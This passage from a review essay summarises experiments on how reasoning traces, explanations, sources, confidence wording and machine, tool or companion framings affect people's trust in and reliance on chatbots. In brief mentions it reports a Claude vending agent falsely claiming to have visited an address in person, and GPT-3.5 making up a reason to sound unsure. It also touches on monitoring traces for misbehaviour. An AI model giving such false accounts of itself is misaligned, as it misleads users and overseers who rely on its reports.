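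When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. These figures therefore don't establish that helpful traces make people worse judges.

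Interviews also show that people easily mistake a justification for a description of the process. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought its responses explained at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses included step-by-step working or sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT had learned to write things that look like explanations because people find them useful.

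### Longer explanations raise confidence

A model's explanation can sound certain even when the probabilities the model calculates indicate uncertainty. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the chosen option as a measure of the model's confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

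They then tested whether people could judge the answers as well as the models could. In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence.

Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer 59% or 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% they would get by guessing. So the models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

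In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest versions contained only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasons.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the statement of confidence.

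People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This finding is less clear, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right and PaLM 2 got 50%. People who expected better may have been right about chatbots in general and wrong only about this set of questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers showed the same questions with explanations of different lengths.

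Participants could rarely rely on their own knowledge instead. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with a larger experiment, whose plan they published in advance. They asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta and then gave their own answer.

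Theta was right on four of each person's eight questions. Its responses gave the answer alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers had prepared the explanations with ChatGPT and found the sources with Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but not search the internet themselves.

| Theta's response | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong |
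|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Shown only Theta's answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

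Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether its answer was right or wrong, which supports the older finding by Bansal and colleagues. But the increase was again larger for right answers (11.0 percentage points) than for wrong ones (4.6). Explanations raised the share of questions people answered correctly, averaged over the two cases, from 44.5% to 47.7%, which is still slightly below the 50% expected from chance.

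People didn't seem to notice any difference in quality between Theta's justifications for right and wrong answers, which they rated 5.52 and 5.51 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations also made them less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it also gave an explanation. Outside an experiment, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

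Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

So contradictions made some readers more cautious, but most still accepted the answer. This comparison is less reliable than the rest of the experiment because the researchers found the contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than assigning them at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. A contradiction would be harder to spot in a long or technical explanation.

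Sources worked better. Compared with the answer alone, they made people agree with Theta more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Adding sources to an explanation had a similar but smaller effect.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any and 19.5% for people without links. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for all of the difference.

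### Comparing the remedies

Making people suspicious of an AI system is fairly easy, but it leads them to reject right answers too, so a good remedy has to make them more selective. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice without making them better at relying on right advice.

The table shows how two of the remedies changed the share of answers people accepted, in percentage points. The figures on arguments for and against come from Palod and colleagues, and the figures on sources come from Kim and colleagues.

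| Remedy | Compared with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | Answer only | +7.3 | −7.3 |
| Arguments for and against | One-sided justification | −6.3 | −11.1 |
| Sources | Answer only | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Sources and explanation | Explanation only | +1.7 | −5.9 |

The evidence is strongest for sources. Kim and colleagues based each figure on about three times as many judgments, and they found a statistically significant difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers. But the sources they showed people were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims, and such links might make a wrong answer more convincing to the many people who never open them.

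Sources are also more useful for some questions than for others. A reader can use a web page to check how many people live in Brazil, but not to check whether a patient's sex influenced a model's diagnosis.

Arguments for and against an answer could help readers where there is nothing to look up. Sarkar recommended presenting them, as did Herrewijnen and colleagues, and the results here are encouraging but weak. In the integral problem, for example, R1's answer was right. V3 argued for it by going through the calculation, and against it by listing mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, without finding one in the answer. An attentive reader could take this as a sign that the answer was right, but a less attentive one might see only two arguments of similar length and become less sure of it.

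Asking a chatbot to reconsider may not be enough to change people's answers. In Kim and colleagues' study of 16 people, participants repeated their questions using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The study was small, and participants chose their prompts, so it can't show how well any one prompt works.

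The third remedy is to make an explanation sound only as confident as the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this using existing answers from their second experiment. They kept only the cases in which the explanation sounded unsure when the model's confidence was low, or sounded sure when it was high. In these cases, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy better, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was still more accurate.

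The researchers' university announced that AI tools "can be trained" to give explanations that help people gauge uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers did not train a model to do this, and no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might learn to rely on such a system more than these results suggest, or they might start to ignore its warnings.

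An explanation can also express the right amount of doubt for the wrong reasons. One question in the study was about two carts that collide and stick together. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not move in the same direction afterwards, which is impossible if they are stuck together. GPT-3.5 had apparently made up a reason to fit the requested tone. A plain statement of confidence would avoid this problem, and people in the study judged answers at least as well without the reasons.

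Knowing a system's confidence doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people trust a system more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Spillner and colleagues attribute this to people and the system making mistakes on the same cases. Knowing that the system is unsure doesn't help people much if they have no better answer.

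The best remedy also depends on how often the system is right. Palod and colleagues and Kim and colleagues set their systems to be wrong half the time, which is useful in an experiment but far more often than most people would tolerate in a product. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and readers accept right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found. Out of 1,000 answers, readers who saw arguments for and against would accept about 7 fewer wrong ones than readers who saw traces, but they would also reject about 66 more right ones. The real numbers would differ, because people would probably become more trusting as they learned the system was reliable. The trade might be worthwhile for someone checking a drug dose, where one wrong answer can do serious harm, but a nuisance for someone settling a bet about Brazil.

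## How calling a system a machine, a tool or a companion changes beliefs about it

How readers interpret a system's explanation may depend on what they think the system is. They get their ideas about it partly from using it and partly from how companies, journalists and teachers describe it. *Metaphorical framing* means presenting a system as something familiar, such as a tool, a machine or a companion. Several experiments have tested whether such framing changes what people believe about AI systems and how they use the systems' answers.

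### What a metaphor carries over

A metaphor carries expectations from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one. Someone who hears that a program is an administrative assistant will expect it to know their calendar but not any recipes, although nobody has told them what it can do. If they hear that it is like a toddler, they will expect it to understand some of what they say and get a lot wrong.

These expectations can influence later decisions. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes psychological research in which some people read about crime as a virus infecting their city and others read about it as a beast preying on the city. Those who read the virus description were more likely to favour rehabilitating criminals over punishing them.

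Some of the expectations that come with a label may be wrong. A human assistant can usually remember why they booked an earlier train, so a user who thinks of a chatbot as an assistant may assume that it can too, and take its explanation as a memory.

Psychologists have found that people judge each other mainly on *warmth*, which includes being good-natured and sincere, and *competence*, which includes being intelligent and skilful. People also judge machines this way, so researchers can choose metaphors that raise or lower expectations of a machine's warmth or competence.

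### Low expectations, better reviews

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested four metaphors for a travel-booking chatbot in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. In ratings collected beforehand, a "trained professional travel assistant" was warm and competent, a "shrewd travel executive" was competent but cold, a "toddler" was warm but not competent, and an "inexperienced teenager" was neither.

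In the first experiment, 140 people planned a holiday from Montreal by text chat. Most read one of the metaphors before they began, and a comparison group read none. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who looked up flights and hotels in a fixed database and kept their replies neutral. The workers didn't know which metaphor each person had read, so the metaphor was the only planned difference. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human.

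The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Metaphor | Expected ease of use | Ease of use afterwards | Willing to keep using it | Willing to cooperate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low competence (toddler, teenager) | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 | 4.39 |
| High competence (professional, executive) | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.69 |

People who expected less of a service rated it higher than people who expected more of the same service. But people were more willing to cooperate with a system described as warm than with one described as cold (4.23 against 3.85), and they spent about four minutes longer talking to it.

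A second experiment, with 120 other people, compared five warm metaphors of increasing competence: toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. Willingness to keep using the system was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional. Most of the drop came between the toddler and the other four, which did not differ reliably from one another.

Two theories make opposite predictions about how expectations affect ratings. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so high expectations should raise ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected, so high expectations should lower ratings. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that contrast explains their results for competence and that assimilation partly explains those for warmth.

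The results fit contrast theory only loosely, because even the people who expected a competent system weren't disappointed on average. Their ease-of-use rating rose from 3.10 before the task to 3.58 after it, though they were less pleasantly surprised than the others. People may also have graded the system described as a toddler on an easier scale. That would explain the ease-of-use ratings better than why people said they would keep using the system.

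People also said they were less likely to try a system when it was described as less competent. In a third study, 80 people read a description without using the system and rated how likely they were to try it. Those who read a high-competence metaphor averaged 2.95, and those who read a low-competence one averaged 1.50. A company that called its product a toddler might please its users but would have trouble attracting them. The researchers also had people rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots, including Replika and Microsoft's Xiaoice. These descriptions suggested a level of competence between that of a recent graduate and that of a trained professional.

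### Would this work with today's systems?

Khadpe and colleagues used human operators so that their findings would still apply as AI systems improved. In principle they might, because contrast theory is about the gap between what people expect and what they experience, which can be large or small however capable the system is. But there are at least two reasons to doubt that the effect would be as strong now.

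People no longer depend on a description to know what a chatbot is like. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who said they knew little about AI, yet about 86% of the 470 people in their first study had already used ChatGPT. Someone who has seen a chatbot write a decent cover letter is unlikely to expect it to perform like a toddler just because it is labelled as one.

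People can be disappointed only by failures they notice. In the travel task, the operator apologised when the database didn't contain what someone wanted, which made the system's limits obvious. Today's chatbots often give a fluent wrong answer instead, and readers in the experiments on exam problems accepted about half of those. If users don't notice the mistakes, describing a system as highly competent may cause little disappointment and still lead people to trust it too much.

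The study also lasted one session of about 15 minutes and measured what people said they would do, so it can't show whether anyone who liked the system described as a toddler would have used it again the following week.

### The metaphors people choose themselves

Cheng and colleagues studied the metaphors people already have for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans, in monthly samples that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Four months are missing because of technical problems. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like" and explained why. The researchers removed some answers, including those that looked as though ChatGPT had written them, and had 11,790 metaphors left.

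A program grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers combined these groups into 20 themes. The most common themes were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 2% of people described AI as a friend, 1% as a god and 0.5% as a thief.

The researchers then scored each metaphor automatically. For human-likeness, they used a language model to compare how probable "he" or "she" was in place of "AI" with how probable "it" was. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to words people associate with those qualities.

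Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, and comparisons to a computer or search engine became less common.

The direction of these changes is more informative than their size, because warmth is scored from −1 to 1 and a small rise from a low starting point can be a large percentage. The scoring also mistakenly rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, though such errors matter less in an average of about a thousand answers. The researchers surveyed different people each month, so the figures track the public as a whole rather than individuals.

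People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent trusted it more and were more willing to adopt it. People who compared AI to a brain or a god also trusted it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it much less. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the 20 metaphor themes and the three scores raised this to 21%.

Cheng and colleagues say that these correlations can't show cause and effect. Calling AI a friend might make someone trust it, but people who already trust it may be more likely to call it a friend. Each person also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so thinking of a thief may have put some people in a suspicious mood.

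Competence seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. In the survey, people who saw AI as competent were more willing to adopt it, whereas Khadpe's travellers preferred the chatbot they had expected to be incompetent. This is probably because people judge a system against a metaphor they read before using it, while a metaphor they come up with themselves often expresses what they have already concluded. The survey result is consistent with Khadpe's third study, in which people who hadn't used the system were more interested in a competent one.

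### Machines, tools and companions

To measure how a description affects beliefs, researchers have to assign people to hear different descriptions. Chen and colleagues did this with short videos about large language models, based on three ways of explaining a complex system that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called *stances*. The *physical stance* explains what a system does by its causal mechanism, the *design stance* by its purpose, and the *intentional stance* by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims.

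The physical, design and intentional stances can all apply to the same event. When a chatbot is asked for 36 + 59 and answers 95, someone taking the physical stance would describe the activity passing through its layers. Someone taking the design stance would say that its developers built it to answer questions, and someone taking the intentional stance would say that it knows the sum and wants to help.

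Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator, similar introductions and conclusions, and a section on how models learn from data. The rest differed:

- **Machine (physical stance):** how a model predicts the next word, using "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." as an example.
- **Tool (design stance):** what people use models for, with tips such as asking specific questions.
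- **Companion (intentional stance):** how models can provide company. The narrator compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). These ratings measure *mind attribution*, which means crediting a system with mental capacities.

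| Rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness, asked separately | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. People still rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale, so few of them can have believed afterward that chatbots have feelings. The category names are informal. The researchers grouped capacities that people rated in similar ways, which is why intentions count as emotional.

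Some of the increase may come from people repeating what they had just heard. The narrator of the companion video said that models show empathy and understand the user's situation, and the survey told people to draw on what they had learned from the video. When Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, the difference remained. So people generalised beyond the video's claims, although someone who accepts that a system has empathy can easily believe that it has intentions too.

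People who watched the machine or tool video didn't attribute less mind to language models than people who watched no video. Perhaps most people already thought of language models as something like machines or tools.

Those two videos did affect other attitudes. Average agreement with "I trust the results from LLMs" was 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, even though the companion video made models seem most human. The two groups that saw neither video fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both.

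People who had watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15) than people who had watched nothing (4.70). This is probably due more to the videos' content than to the words "tool" and "machine", since people who have just received tips on writing requests have good reason to feel more confident about writing them.

### When the answer contradicts itself

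Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI system from Kim and colleagues' study of explanations and sources. Theta always gave an explanation. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones. For example, one response about the sunken city of Port Royal began with the claim that people can scuba dive there, followed by the claim that the government had completely banned diving.

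The companion video again raised mind attribution, but the videos made no clear difference to how often people agreed with Theta. The average agreement rate was 76.58% after the companion video, 75.10% after the machine video, 74.42% after the tool video and 75.83% with no video.

The groups differed when the researchers separated consistent answers from contradictory ones. People who had watched the machine video agreed with 87.26% of the consistent answers and 57.05% of the contradictory ones, compared with averages of 85.15% and 62.33% across all four groups. This implies that the other three groups agreed with roughly 64% of the contradictory answers, about 7 percentage points more than the machine group.

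Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. The video's explanation of how a model works may matter more than the label, since people who have just learned that a model writes one probable word after another may be less surprised when its sentences don't fit together. A company that only called its chatbot a machine might not make people as vigilant.

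It is also unclear whether the extra caution would make people more accurate. The researchers designed the study so that contradictory answers were correct exactly as often as consistent ones, which meant rejecting them gave no advantage overall. Across all the groups, people answered about 45% of the questions correctly whether the AI's answers were contradictory or consistent. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error, so the caution might help. But people who had watched the machine video still accepted more than half of the contradictory answers.

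### Does the wording alone change trust?

The three videos differed in their information as well as in their metaphors. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing wording alone. It described 16 invented AI products, such as an email assistant and a skin-diagnosis service, in fewer than 80 words each. Every description had a human-like version and a plain technical one. The email assistant, for instance, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other.

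The human-like versions described the product as thinking or knowing, as acting independently, as communicating with people, or in biological terms such as "neural". The researchers showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described in human-like language and the other not, and asked them one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better results.

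When people chose for themselves, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. The difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on the other question. With nearly 5,000 choices, a general preference of more than two or three percentage points either way would probably have shown up.

Some products were exceptions. People favoured the human-like wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but the plain wording for Judy, one of two legal systems. With so many comparisons, a few such results could be due to chance. The result for recommendation systems and personal assistants is a little more convincing because it appeared in both of the study's surveys, which used different kinds of human-like wording.

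The study also found that some readers of the plain descriptions didn't realise the product was AI. One wrote that they would trust the email assistant with their data "more than any AI". Another thought a legal system would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but it did use them, and the description had called them "weighted networks". Replacing misleading metaphors with plain wording may stop people from imagining a mind in the system, but it can also stop them from applying what they already know about AI's weaknesses.

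Participants had to choose between two products, and some said they trusted neither and had picked the one that could do less harm if it failed. The result therefore shows that the wording rarely decided which product people preferred, but it doesn't show how much they trusted either one. The study also used short descriptions of products that nobody could try, so longer descriptions or repeated exposure could still have an effect.

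### Mind attribution, trust and reliance can move separately

The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to the system, but they trusted it less than people who watched the tool video did, and the companion video had no clear effect on reliance. These results don't fit the common worry that if a system seems more human, users will trust it more and then rely on it more. The machine video made people rely less on contradictory answers without changing how much of a mind they thought the system had.

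When people choose their own metaphors for AI, more human-like metaphors don't always go with more trust either. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, women used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older people also used more human-like metaphors than younger people, but they trusted AI more. Trust presumably depends on the kind of person people have in mind, such as a thief or a teacher.

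In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who credited language models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, but found no such link for emotional capacities. This makes sense for factual questions, where people have reason to agree with a system if they think it knows things, whether or not they think it has intentions.

Ratings of cognitive capacities are only weakly linked to agreement. Even if the link were causal, a half-point rise in those ratings, like the one after the companion video, would increase agreement from 75% to only about 76.5%. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small, so it doesn't rule out that the video slightly influenced reliance.

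Factual questions are also an odd way to test a message about companionship. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), people read a description that either credited an AI companion with a mind or denied that it had one, then talked to the companion and rated it. Most people were sceptical from the start. Even on companionship, where a companion metaphor should matter most, the effect was partial. Reading that the AI had a mind made people somewhat less sceptical that it could give a sense of being together, but not that it could help them grow as a person.

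It is unclear how long these effects last. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, some people rated the system's mental capacities before using Theta and others afterwards. Among those who watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 before use and 5.41 after. The researchers take this as a sign that using the system weakens the message. But the tool group's rating was also lower after use (4.79, against 5.33), so the gap between the two groups didn't shrink. A few minutes with a system that was wrong half the time may simply have lowered people's opinion of its abilities, whatever they had been told about it.

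Outside an experiment, people hear many descriptions of the same system, and some conflict. A user might read a news story about chatbots as prediction machines and see an advertisement for an AI friend on the same day. Chen and colleagues tested only the immediate effect of one message, and they say it is not yet known which description would affect beliefs more when people hear conflicting ones.

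## How human terms in the system's own account are read

AI systems also use metaphors about themselves. A chatbot writes "I thought you meant the other file", an agent explains a mistake with "I panicked", and the interface labels a block of text "thinking". A reader can take these words as literal reports, convenient shorthand, or phrases the model picked up from human writing. Someone who takes "I panicked" literally may try to keep the agent calm, while someone who reads it as a stock phrase will look for another cause.

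### Five seconds of "thinking"

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people in the United States tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. The chatbot, which used GPT-4o, replied to each problem with a short suggestion.

Two of the three groups first saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds. One group of 77 people read promises of emotional support, such as a safe environment and empathy, while the other, of 80 people, read promises of expertise, such as evidence-based strategies. The third group, also of 77 people, saw no thinking.

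The researchers had GPT-4o write the panel's text, a sentence or two about the values and intentions behind a reply. The panel didn't show how the chatbot arrived at its suggestion. The researchers generated the suggestions with the same instructions for every group, so differences in the ratings should come from the display and not the advice.

The first three rows of the table use a scale from 0 to 100, and the others use a scale from 1 to 7.

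| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Wanting to talk to it again | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Emotional thinking made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than expert thinking or no thinking did, and warmer and more empathic than no thinking did. Expert thinking raised the score for understanding and trust by about 10 points compared with no thinking. But three of the four questions behind that score are about whether the chatbot understood the person, and only one is about trust, so it is unclear whether trust itself rose. The researchers write that the display shaped perceptions of competence, but the differences in competence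 ratings were not statistically significant.

The panel stayed up for five seconds on every problem, but some participants took the wait as a sign of effort. One who saw expert thinking wrote that "it was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". The group without a panel apparently didn't have this wait, which may explain some of the difference between that group and the others, but not why the two kinds of thinking had different effects.

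The display also raised expectations that the chatbot didn't always meet. After reading the expert thinking, one participant expected a strategic, personalised answer and was disappointed to get a basic one, much as contrast theory would predict. Others found the promises of empathy patronising or fake.

Cox and colleagues show that a few lines of text can change what sort of helper people think they are talking to. They didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice, so the study doesn't show whether people rely on the helper more. Personal advice also has no set of correct answers to check it against.

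### Seeming to reason and seeming to know more

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explain how seeing a system's reasoning could lead people to rely on it. A trace in which the model seems to make an assumption, reconsider the evidence and change its mind resembles a person working through a problem. This makes the system seem able to judge and decide, so it becomes natural to leave a judgement to it.

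Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to a system when it seems able to reason and they also believe it knows more than they do. Seeming able to reason isn't enough by itself, since humans can reason, but most of them are the wrong people to ask for a drug dose. Lack and colleagues call human-likeness a "vehicle" for deference and say that perceived superiority drives it.

They trace this belief partly to an old assumption that machines are precise and objective. A chatbot seems to combine those qualities with human understanding. A reader may then accept the system's conclusion without weighing the evidence, as patients often do with a doctor's. Human terms may also make a narrow skill look like a broad one. A person who can spot pneumonia on a chest scan can usually diagnose other conditions too, but an AI system that spots pneumonia may be able to do nothing else.

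The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues did not test it experimentally. They say the evidence from general use is largely anecdotal, and most of the studies they cite concern medical decisions. In one, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts commented that "the model must know something I don't". That is the attitude they describe, but a few comments can't show how common it is. In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. This could be because doctors have less reason to think a system knows more than they do, but they are also better at spotting mistakes.

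They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give users reasons for their answers. That recommendation goes further than the evidence supports. In the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

The closest data come from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), in which 410 people in the United States compared the populations of pairs of countries. After each of 40 answers, participants saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people in an earlier study and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants were. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the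 time.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as knowing and reasoning, averaged 59. The ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who credited it with almost no experience, people took its advice about 3 percentage points more often for every 10 extra points they gave it for intelligence. People who credited it with more experience took its advice slightly less often.

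People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). If researchers had asked only about trust, they might have concluded that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people rely on it.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They found that a system's competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how human it seemed. Warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what another person thinks or feels) predicted both.

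These results fit the claim that seeming human isn't enough to make people defer, but they don't establish that perceived superiority makes people defer. The intelligence ratings in Colombatto and colleagues' study combine reasoning with knowing, which Lack and colleagues want to separate. The ratings are also only correlated with advice-taking. People unsure of their geography may have both switched more and thought more highly of ChatGPT. A better test would show everyone the same reasoning trace, but tell some people that the system knows more about the subject than they do and others that it knows less.

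### The dispute over the word "thinking"

In *Position*, Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's trace "thinking" or even "reasoning". They prefer "intermediate tokens", which describes only where the text appears. In their view, the human terms give readers false confidence and lead researchers in unproductive directions.

One example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers presented as among the most impressive behaviours of their R1 model. The model had written "aha" in a trace. People usually say "aha" when something has just changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that the only difference after the word is one more token in the text.

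That reply is too quick, because a model's internal activity can contain things the text doesn't show, such as the rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. A short piece of text can also matter a great deal, though in Du and colleagues' geometry problem only one of two similar self-checks did. An "aha" might therefore mark a real turning point or nothing. A reader can't tell which from the word, so the practical warning holds even though the argument for it is weak.

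The label "thinking" also encourages people to treat a long trace as a sign of hard work. Kambhampati's group trained a model on complicated mazes and then gave it grids with no walls between the start and the goal. A search algorithm can solve these with very little computation, but the model failed on them and often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it reached its length limit.

Making traces readable may also make them less useful. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek then trained it on carefully chosen English traces, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, its answers became less accurate. In their group's studies, R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret.

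They therefore want developers to optimise traces only for accurate answers, even if the traces stop looking like language. People who need to trust an answer should have it verified instead. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, want traces to stay readable so that automated monitors can catch misbehaviour. METR found that traces almost always revealed a clue the model needed, which is a good reason to keep them readable. The finding doesn't settle whether a trace should be called "thinking", because a monitor can find the clue either way.

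Kambhampati and colleagues also qualify their position. They accept that a trace may have a meaning people can read, but object to relying on it. They exempt the commands an agent sends to other software, which have to mean something outside the model. They set aside explanations written after the answer, so their argument doesn't directly cover an agent that later writes "I panicked".

### Why people keep using mental terms

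Mental terms are short and often useful for predicting what an AI system will do. For example, people can often guess how ChatGPT will respond to a request by imagining a helpful assistant with certain beliefs and goals. A complete description of the model's calculations would be more precise but useless for this purpose.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) defends this practice against the objection that a model is "just" predicting the next token. One description of a system doesn't automatically rule out another, as Dennett's stances also illustrate. A person still has beliefs even though neuroscientists can describe their brain in terms of cells and signals.

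Some mental terms are easier to defend than others when applied to an AI system. People say that a helicopter flies, although it doesn't flap its wings, but few would say that a submarine swims. "Fly" covers many ways of moving through the air, whereas "swim" requires a particular kind of movement. Shevlin calls terms like "fly" *shallow* and terms like "swim" *deep*. He suggests that belief and desire are fairly shallow, so a system might have them by functioning in the right way. Pain and nausea are deep because they depend on particular bodily processes, and he suspects that emotions are too. If he is right, a system's "I thought" or "I wanted" could be true in a sense in which its "I panicked" could not.

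But this defence applies to terms that observers use to predict behaviour, and gives much less support to terms that a system applies to itself. People constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, and a model trained on their writing will do the same whether or not the words are true of it. Shevlin gives the example of a Claude model that ran a vending business in Anthropic's offices. It claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

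### Role-play as a middle position

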